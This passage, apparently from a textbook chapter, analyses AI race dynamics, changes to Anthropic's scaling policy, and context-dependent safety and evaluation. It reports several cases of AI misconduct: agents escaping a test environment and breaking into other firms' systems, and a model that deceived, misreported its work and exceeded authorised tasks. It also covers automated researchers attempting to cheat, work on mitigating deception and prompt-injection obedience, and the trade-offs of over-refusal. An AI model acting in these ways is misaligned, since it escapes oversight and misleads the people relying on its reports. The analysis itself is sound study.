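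The two inequalities describe different motives. If *c* > *a*, a laboratory would take advantage of a rival that waits, and if *d* > *b*, it fears being the only one to wait. A regulator could remove only the first motive. Suppose it fines a laboratory 2 units for releasing without the test, so that *c* falls to 5 and *d* to 2. Releasing while the rival waits is now worse than waiting too (5 < 6), but waiting alone is still worse than releasing (1 < 2). Each laboratory now wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, which is essentially a problem of trust. A fine of 4 would also remove the fear of waiting alone and make delay the dominant choice.

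In the trust problem, the outcome depends on what each laboratory expects. If A thinks B will delay with probability *p*, delaying is worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and releasing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one half. A laboratory that thinks its rival is 60% likely to delay will therefore delay too, and one that thinks the chance is 40% will release, even if both have the same values. Reliable news that the rival is delaying can solve a trust problem but not a prisoner's dilemma, where a laboratory that hears the news can still gain by releasing first.

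Laboratories release many models, which can make restraint worthwhile because rivals can answer one early release with another. The textbook warns that repetition isn't enough. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning applies if laboratories believe that one particular system will settle the whole contest, because they then treat its release as the last round.

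### How much safety a leader can afford

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest of that kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
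- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
- If a rival succeeds safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the strongest leads the second by an amount Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. How safe that is depends on what would tempt the second team to cut its precautions:

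1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ.
2. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is the chance that its own AI works safely.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
4. The second team therefore stays back as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

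The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if that ratio is above 1. A lead of 0.2 means that the second team could close the gap by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions. With that lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which means a 40% chance of a safe outcome and a 60% chance of disaster. The second team's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether or not it overtakes the leader. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would be just under 0.4 if it overtook the leader and 0.3 if it didn't, so it would cut its precautions to win.

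Enmity matters as much as the size of the lead. With the same lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 lowers the chance of a safe outcome to 20%, and an enmity of 0.2 or less allows total safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the overall risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they don't know even that. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 0.5, two teams | µ = 0.5, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
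|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 78% | 86% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

When µ is small, teams differ little in capability, so skimping on safety can easily decide the race. The risk is much lower when µ is large, because capability then decides the winner. Extra teams usually add to the danger. When all capabilities are public, they do so because the two strongest teams are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

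They were surprised to find that the race is never more dangerous when teams don't know one another's capabilities or their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety. They suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research towards approaches in which skimping on safety gains little. They add that secrecy about capabilities can make trust harder to build.

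The model leaves out a lot, as the paper acknowledges. Every team has the same enmity towards every other, everyone knows how safe each project is, and the teams go straight to the final outcome instead of reacting to each other over time. The model also has only one race with one winner, and no government or customer punishes recklessness. Assuming that teams know the danger may make the model too optimistic. A real developer that wrongly believes its system is 95% safe doesn't know it is gambling, so it has no reason to stop, and the textbook suggests that races may favour competitors who underestimate the risk. The model is therefore more useful for showing which changes would help or hurt than for forecasting figures like the 40% in the example.

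### Whether cheaper safety relieves the pressure

One possible change is to reduce how much competitors lose by taking precautions. Hendrycks and colleagues relied on this idea in their 2021 agenda when they argued that technical research would ease the pressure to take shortcuts, and both models support their reasoning. If researchers made the three-month test quicker, so that delaying was worth 2 units more, *a* would rise to 8 and *b* to 3. The dilemma would turn into a problem of trust, as it did with a fine of 2. In the racing model, suppose that full precautions lowered a team's score by half a point instead of a whole point. The second team would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, the leader could be twice as safe, and the chance of a safe outcome would rise from 40% to 80%.

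Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. In 2023 it announced sets of safeguards that it would introduce as its models became more capable. One set, ASL-3, mainly guards against people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. For ASL-3, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and it activated the safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that it did this alone and at reasonable cost, and that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers.

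Anthropic doubts that this will continue. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND describes a security standard for protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from the most capable state hackers. According to RAND, meeting that standard is not currently possible and will probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic also could not tell from its tests whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

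Cheaper safety methods therefore help once they exist, but developing them takes time, and competition leaves less time for it. The 2021 argument works best for hazards that researchers have studied long before the models become dangerous.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, was a little softer. It described the safety levels as "implicitly" requiring a temporary pause in training.

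The company also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competition pushes developers to improve their safeguards. There is some evidence that competition can work this way. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describes how this happens in hiring. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, and the practices that spread this way may be those that cost little to copy.

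In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the general promise to pause with promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Every competitor at the frontier can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
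| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and some competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one could no longer do useful safety research. In the terms of the two-laboratory game, Anthropic is claiming that *d* > *b*, meaning that waiting alone is worse than racing. Its argument appeals to what is good for the world, but it has the same effect as enmity in the racing model, because a team that expects a rival's victory to be dangerous has a reason to accept more risk to win.

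However, the new policy doesn't fit a pure prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would release early even if all its competitors held back. Anthropic promises to delay if its competitors can all show that they are careful, which is what a company would promise if its problem were not trusting them. The promise is hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier is careful.

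Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is good evidence that competition affects what a company will promise, but weaker evidence that competition reduced the company's spending on safety. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost. But it also wrote that it had not yet faced a situation in which it paused while others raced ahead. It kept its ASL-3 protections and added a duty to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its other reasons, including ambiguous test results and a political climate hostile to regulation, would have counted against the old policy even with fewer competitors. In April, according to the policy's update page, it added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

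Dropping the promise may still have done harm by changing what others expect of laboratories. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by laboratories worthless. When restraint depends on trust, a laboratory that stops believing its rivals will hold back loses its own reason to wait.

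### Pauses and calls for a slowdown

Events in the summer of 2026 gave companies new reasons to hold back. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

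OpenAI's decision to stop training while its competitors continued is a counterexample to the claim that no company can ever slow down alone. But OpenAI stopped after an accident of its own, when continuing also looked unusually risky. A second break-in might have lost it customers or brought in regulators, which would make racing less worthwhile. The pause is weaker evidence about whether a company would give up a lead over a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

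Later in July, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says it asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter was not purely a protest by employees.

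The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single laboratory from slowing down. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer slowing together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. That description covers only two of the dilemma's three conditions, *a* > *d* and *d* > *b*, and both also hold in a problem of trust. The third condition, *c* > *a*, is that a laboratory would gain by breaking away if all the others had really slowed down. The letter isn't evidence either way, because a company would have reason to support a binding agreement whether or not this condition held. A laboratory's behaviour would be evidence only once its competitors had slowed and it had an opportunity to break away.

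Amodei then made a more detailed proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains why he changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023 he saw little use for extra time, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares such work to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach them a great deal, and he thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He proposes three steps:

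1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

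Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. This fits the idea that companies will act alone on measures that don't slow them much, but want other companies to join them on measures that do. Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding capabilities back from the public wouldn't relieve the pressure that worries Amodei most, which comes from companies using AI internally to build better AI.

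Evaluators could help companies trust one another by telling each whether the others are being careful. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information about capability makes a race more dangerous. That doesn't count directly against evaluators, who check precautions, but in practice it is hard to reveal a company's precautions without also revealing its capability. By December, Mowshowitz judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

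The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei describes as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, is voluntary. It can change what companies expect of each other, which may be enough if each would hold back once the others did. If some companies would still gain by breaking away, the accord would need penalties. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would go further. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development. Depending on its penalties, such a law could work like the fine in the two-laboratory example.

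Some observers doubt that the leading companies mean what they say. Scientific American reports that sceptics saw Anthropic's earlier warnings as a business strategy, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering while calling for restraint. A leading company can also gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead. The statements are therefore weak evidence that the companies are willing to make sacrifices, though this doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea. Their actions are better evidence, and so far the companies have mostly accepted outside scrutiny and stopped after accidents.

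Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Only the first reason is about competition. If the other two are enough to reject a pause that everyone joined, then *a* is not larger than *d* for a full stop, and competition isn't what prevents it. Amodei can consistently think that a slower pace would be better for everyone and a complete stop worse. But this means some resistance to a pause would remain even if the companies trusted each other completely.

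### Whether talk of a race creates one

People who describe AI as a race may help to start one. In the models, this could happen in two ways. Talk can raise enmity by persuading each side that the other's victory would be a disaster, which lowers the level of safety a leader can maintain. It can also change what each side expects the other to do. In the trust version of the two-laboratory example, a speech that lowered one side's estimate of the chance that the other would wait from 60% to 40% would be enough to start a race, even if both laboratories preferred to wait.

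Amodei accepts part of this criticism, writing that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes from this admission that Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), leads others to race too, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that a company can set an example without leading, but with less influence. They disagree about how much influence the lead adds and how much it speeds up the field, and neither gives figures for these effects.

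Governments responded to the September essay by stressing rivalry. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. These reactions are compatible with the idea that talking about a race intensifies it, but they don't establish it, because both governments had reasons to compete before Amodei wrote the essay. The employees' letter is an example of the opposite, since its signatories described the competition in order to argue for ending it.

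Proposals to slow AI development can also treat it as a race. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety depends on the leader's lead divided by the enmity between competitors. Restrictions could make the leader safer by lengthening its lead, but they could also raise the enmity. If they increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and the enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of a safe outcome would fall from 40% to about 33%. If the enmity rose only to 0.6, the chance would rise to 50%.

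## What changing the model can and cannot prevent

The models of an AI race assume that a developer who spends enough on precautions will get a safe system. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (since renamed AI as Normal Technology). They argue that even a developer with no rivals and unlimited time couldn't make a model safe by working on the model alone, because whether an output does harm usually depends on where and how people use it.

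### The missing fact

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. A typical message mentions an urgent project deadline and asks the reader to click on a link. An honest colleague might send the same words. The email is fraudulent because of the page it links to, and someone can ask a language model to write the email without showing it that page. The only way to guarantee that the model refuses every phishing request is to have it refuse to write emails at all.

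In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people ask a model for a short, persuasive email with a link in it, and 20 of them are fraudsters whose requests look like everyone else's. If the model writes all the emails, it helps the 20 fraudsters. If it refuses them all, it turns away 9,980 honest users, or 499 for every fraudster stopped. Refusing a random half of the requests leaves that ratio unchanged. More training can't improve it either, because training doesn't reveal which requests come from fraudsters.

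Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other cases. A model has no information about whether the essay it is writing is homework. A propagandist can ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research that found true but misleading content far more influential on social media than false content, by a factor of 50 for vaccine hesitancy. They also argue that most questions a bioterrorist would ask concern general biology, and that the hard steps take place in a laboratory. The bioterrorism example looks weaker now than it did in 2024, because Anthropic could not make a strong case from its later tests that the risk from its models was low.

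The essay allows a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor listed intimate images made without consent as another, but withdrew it after a reader objected that a model can't detect whether the person pictured agreed. They added that refusing to make any nudes is still a worthwhile trade-off for many developers, unlike refusing to write any emails.

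The correction shows that their argument assumes both that the model lacks the fact that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and that refusing everybody would do too much harm. When only the first is true, a crude refusal built into the model is a reasonable safety measure.

Making each model safe separately would also not prevent all misuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each one is safe on its own.

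Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's outputs. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses. They would keep red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but use it as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead it because a developer is better off not looking for misuses it cannot prevent. If it found one, it would have to admit to releasing the model anyway, whereas if it found the model producing a dangerous text, it could train that behaviour away and avoid bad press.

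Their essay is mostly about misuse, and they think the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in its objective. They also deny that aligning models is useless. Cullen's (2024) reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, credits them with important points but objects to blanket statements that rule out measures at either level. He thinks it takes skill to find the best place to intervene. This criticism is fairer to the essay's title than to its contents, but it does identify a gap, since the essay doesn't work out how to choose where to intervene.

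### Testing more than the model

If harm depends on context, tests of the model alone will miss some of it. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed three layers of evaluation, each adding more context. They borrowed the idea from safety engineering. Engineers once assessed each component of a plant separately and added up the results, but this works badly when software and people can interact in many ways.

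| Layer | What evaluators study | The question for misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system's outputs, training data and components | How often does the system produce false statements? |
| Human interaction | People who use the system or see its outputs | Do people believe the false statements, and does a label help? |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the natural environment | Does trust in shared sources of information fall? |

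Capability tests can't measure how people react to a system. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments in which people believed false information more readily in a video than in a text. Two systems could make the same false claim equally often and get the same score for accuracy, yet mislead very different numbers of people. Studies of people using a system can also show that they rely on it too much, that it works badly for some groups, or that they use it for things its designers never planned. Some of these effects take months to appear. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* similarly argues that current tests can detect toxicity or bias in a single answer but miss risks that build up over a long relationship with a system.

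Studies of individual users can miss rare effects that still reach many people. If an assistant with 100 million users led one in 1,000 to adopt a false belief, it would mislead 100,000 people, yet an experiment with 500 users would more likely than not find nobody affected. Other effects appear only across a group. If many writers use the same assistant, each of their stories may improve while the stories become more alike, and a researcher who studies one writer at a time won't notice the similarity.

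The broadest layer is also the hardest to use. Weidinger and colleagues concede that a system's effects on society may be unknown until after release, and they suggest pilot studies, staged releases and forecasts as partial substitutes. Even then, it is hard to tell how much one company's product contributed to a fall in public trust.

A harm that only a wide evaluation can detect may still be fixable by changing the model. For example, if a study finds that nurses trust an assistant too much because it sounds confident, the developer can train it to express doubt. So the three layers are a strong argument for searching more widely for causes, but they don't determine who should fix each problem or how.

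### How far evaluation had changed by 2026

The same group at Google DeepMind surveyed existing evaluations to see which layers they covered. In the later, peer-reviewed version, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between 2018 and December 2023. They found three gaps:

- **Context.** Most evaluations studied the model's outputs in isolation. Few examined people using a system, or its effects on society.
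- **Risks.** Evaluations were scarce for several known dangers, including malicious use and harm to people's autonomy. Even well-studied dangers had thin coverage. Of 95 evaluations of toxic content and unfair portrayal, 23% measured bias by linking two genders with occupations.
- **Media.** Most evaluations covered text only. Four covered audio, and none covered video.

None of the more recent studies of evaluation practice repeats that count, so the evidence of change since then is indirect. The largest, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers social impacts such as bias, privacy, energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They scored each as 0 (no evaluation), 1 (a vague mention), 2 (results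 with little explanation) or 3 (enough detail to interpret the results). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third parties' evaluations averaged 2.64.

The method probably explains part of that difference. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, so most of those papers would naturally describe one in detail, whereas a developer scored 0 for every topic it left out. The trend among developers is better evidence. Their average score for environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later, so developers had mostly stopped reporting what they evidently knew how to report. Reporting on bias also declined overall but recovered in the last quarter studied. One developer told the researchers that companies avoid discussing the environment because it has become a touchy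 subject, and another said that bias is something "we downplay" in the current political climate.

These figures don't mean that safety testing as a whole has declined. Reuel and colleagues left out reports by outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR, because those cover other dangers, such as biological weapons. They also excluded effects on people and society that depend on how someone deploys a model, so they didn't measure the two wider layers directly.

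Other recent papers suggest that the gap in context has persisted. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) call current evaluation insufficient for judging how AI performs in real use. Their co-authors include researchers at Microsoft, Anthropic and universities. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) argues that audits of a model and audits of a finished application both miss effects that build up as components interact, and that no single company in the supply chain can see or control them all. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (May 2026) still described many evaluations as purely or mainly technical. Researchers now seem to agree widely that evaluation should include people and institutions, but practice has changed much less.

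### Making society harder to harm

The systemic safety measures in Hendrycks's textbook strengthen whatever an attacker would target, so they work whether or not the model is safe.

Cyberdefence is the simplest case. If a software company uses AI to find and patch a flaw, it closes that route to every attacker, human or machine, including those who use a model without safeguards. Detecting pathogens early gives people more time to respond to an outbreak, but doesn't stop one from starting. If cases double every three days, health officials who notice an outbreak nine days sooner face an eighth as many cases when they begin to respond. Ventilation and masks then slow the spread, whether the pathogen came from a laboratory or a market.

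Phishing provides some evidence that such defences work. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that email scanners and lists of malicious addresses have become pretty good over a couple of decades, though they give no figures. But scanners have to keep improving as attacks multiply. A scanner that stops 95% of phishing emails lets 5 of every 100 through. If AI triples the number sent from 100 to 300, 15 get through, and the scanner would have to stop more than 98% to get back to 5.

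Narayanan and Kapoor also worked with a larger group on a way to measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology, given existing defences. The group concluded that openly released models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but substantial risk in the making of intimate images without consent. This supports the idea that strong defences can make a capability less dangerous, but the conclusion was about the models of early 2024. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a reason not to assume that cyberdefence will keep up without effort.

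For pathogens the evidence is weaker still, since no known attack with an AI-designed pathogen has tested the defences. Even so, ventilation and pandemic preparation are probably worth the money just for protection against existing viruses, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay commented.

According to the essay, a drawback of defences outside the model is that the burden falls mainly on people other than the developers. For instance, because any picture might now be artificial, people everywhere have to learn new ways of checking what is real. The developers earn money from the models and bear little of this burden, so relying on resilience alone would weaken their reason to make less harmful products.

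### When the hazard is the model's own behaviour

A model-level safeguard can be useful even if people can get around it. Someone whose request is refused can rephrase it, look for another model or do the work without one, but each of these takes time or skill that some people don't have. The benefit is limited because a determined attacker will pick the least protected model that can do the job. The benefit grows as more developers adopt similar safeguards, as some did after Anthropic introduced its classifiers.

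A developer that runs its model as an online service can also monitor how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and perhaps the attack itself, while the model has to judge each request as it arrives. The developer can therefore do much to prevent misuse even if training the model does little. They admit that developers had published too little to show how well such monitoring works.

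The argument about missing facts is much weaker for an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. A chatbot gives text to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent sends the email, runs the program or deletes the file itself. An agent that both wrote the email and built the page behind the link would have the fact that the chatbot lacked. If an agent exceeds its instructions or gives a false account of its work, no ill-meaning user is involved, and the agent had the information it needed to behave better.

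In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had fallen short in internal tests of alignment. The company had planned to release the model in October for complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use external tools when doing so could create safety risks, but that it had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard.

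These faults would appear almost anywhere the model was used. A bank, a hospital and a software firm all need to know what an agent has done on their behalf, and an email scanner can't give them that information. In this case safety is close to being a property of the model, and testing the model exposed the problem before customers encountered it. Context still affects how much damage the faults do, since an agent with access to a single folder can do less harm than one with access to a payment system.

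Finding a fault is easier than removing it, however, and the Astra case is evidence only of finding. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further. It also reports that OpenAI has introduced software meant to flag unusual behaviour by agents within 15 minutes, so the company isn't relying on training alone. (Whether a company runs its tests and monitoring competently is a matter of organisation as much as of technology.)

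### Training the faults away

Better evidence on removing faults comes from an experiment published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten alignment failures, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion), seeking power, inventing facts, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked as follows:

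1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Five others each proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, itself an AI model, read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by training on test questions.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five public tests.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

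The score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training covers:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

If a model passes 40% of a test before training and 85% afterwards, it has gained 45 of a possible 60 points, closing 75% of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 40% on another scores 60%, and a method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero overall. They also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, as measured by three standard tests.

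Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a more realistic trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its usual alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

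The agents' lead over human researchers is less impressive than it looks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six experienced researchers averaged 20%. But the agents' figure was the best of more than 150 attempts, and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

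A failure could count as mitigated without being solved, and at the low end of the range, nearly three quarters of the gap remained. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have any. Anthropic also didn't check whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which matters for agents that go through a lot of it. A monitor found attempts to cheat by the automated researchers in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

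The result nonetheless counts against general pessimism about fixing models. It doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor on phishing, because none of the ten failures involves writing an innocent-looking email for someone with a hidden purpose. Even the test of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, used disguised requests that were harmful in themselves. The experiment mostly covers kinds of failure to which Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument applies less strongly.

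Correcting one agent may not be enough when several work together. In a separate study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. A developer could train models for teamwork, but it would first have to test them as a team.

### Which harms the argument covers

The claim that safety is not a model property holds for the misuse of ordinary outputs, such as emails, accurate summaries and homework help. Honest and dishonest requests for these look alike, and refusing both would make the model useless. The claim also holds for harms that appear only over long use or across many users, including excessive reliance on AI and falling trust in the media. Developers can sometimes reduce these harms by changing the model, but they can't find them by testing the model alone.

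Changing the model can only partly prevent it from helping with weapons and hacking. A model often can't tell a student from an attacker, but refusing a narrow set of questions about dangerous pathogens inconveniences most people very little compared with the harm it might prevent. Refusals hinder more legitimate work in computer security, where defenders need much of the same help as attackers, so prevention there has to rely more on patching software and monitoring accounts.

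The claim fails for content that is harmful no matter who asks for it. It also fails for an agent that deceives its user or exceeds its authority, because that behaviour comes from the model and persists wherever the model is deployed. Restricting the agent's access can limit the damage, but only changing the model removes the cause.

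## Organisational causes of accidents

A developer that knows how to correct a reckless agent still has to notice the fault in time, and someone must have the authority to stop the work. This depends on schedules, who reports to whom, and how the person on call responds to an alarm. Investigators of industrial accidents have studied these matters for decades, and in 2022 Hendrycks and his co-authors drew on their work to argue that AI safety has to include the organisations that build AI.

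### Accidents without a single broken part

Investigators used to work backwards from the damage, through a chain of events, to one "root cause", such as a part that broke or a worker who made a mistake. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* rejects this method for complex systems because their causes often feed back on each other. For example, a team that falls behind schedule may skip some inspections. The faults it misses then cause further delays, which lead it to skip more inspections. Nothing in that loop is the root cause, so it is more useful to ask how each factor contributed.

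This is why the paper counts both a system's inherent hazards and systemic hazards, which come from its surroundings. An AI model's tendency to deceive is an inherent hazard. Systemic hazards could include a safety team with too few people or too little computing power, rewards only for making models more capable, and leaders who don't understand a warning. Hendrycks and his co-author Mantas Mazeika give most weight to safety culture, meaning the attitudes and beliefs about safety among the people who build a system. They follow the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who considers it the most important factor to fix.

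A systemic hazard can still have a technical remedy. If a monitoring tool gives fewer false alarms, for instance, operators are less likely to start ignoring it.

*Pragmatic AI Safety* draws on evidence from other industries because nobody can run a controlled trial on existential catastrophes. It suggests relying on factors that have mattered across many dangerous technologies, since comparing AI with only one, such as rockets or power plants, could mislead. It also argues that a factor can matter even if nobody can trace a particular disaster to it, just as smoking causes cancer although a doctor may be unable to say whether it caused one patient's tumour.

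The smoking comparison supports taking indirect causes seriously, but similar evidence would be hard to gather for AI. Researchers established the danger of smoking by comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and there are only a few leading AI developers to compare. The posts also concede that research with only an indirect link to safety can drift from its purpose.

### Two ways to repair the Challenger

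The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. At the televised hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman showed that a rubber seal in its rockets would fail in the cold. Someone who looks only at components would replace the seal with one that works at low temperatures.

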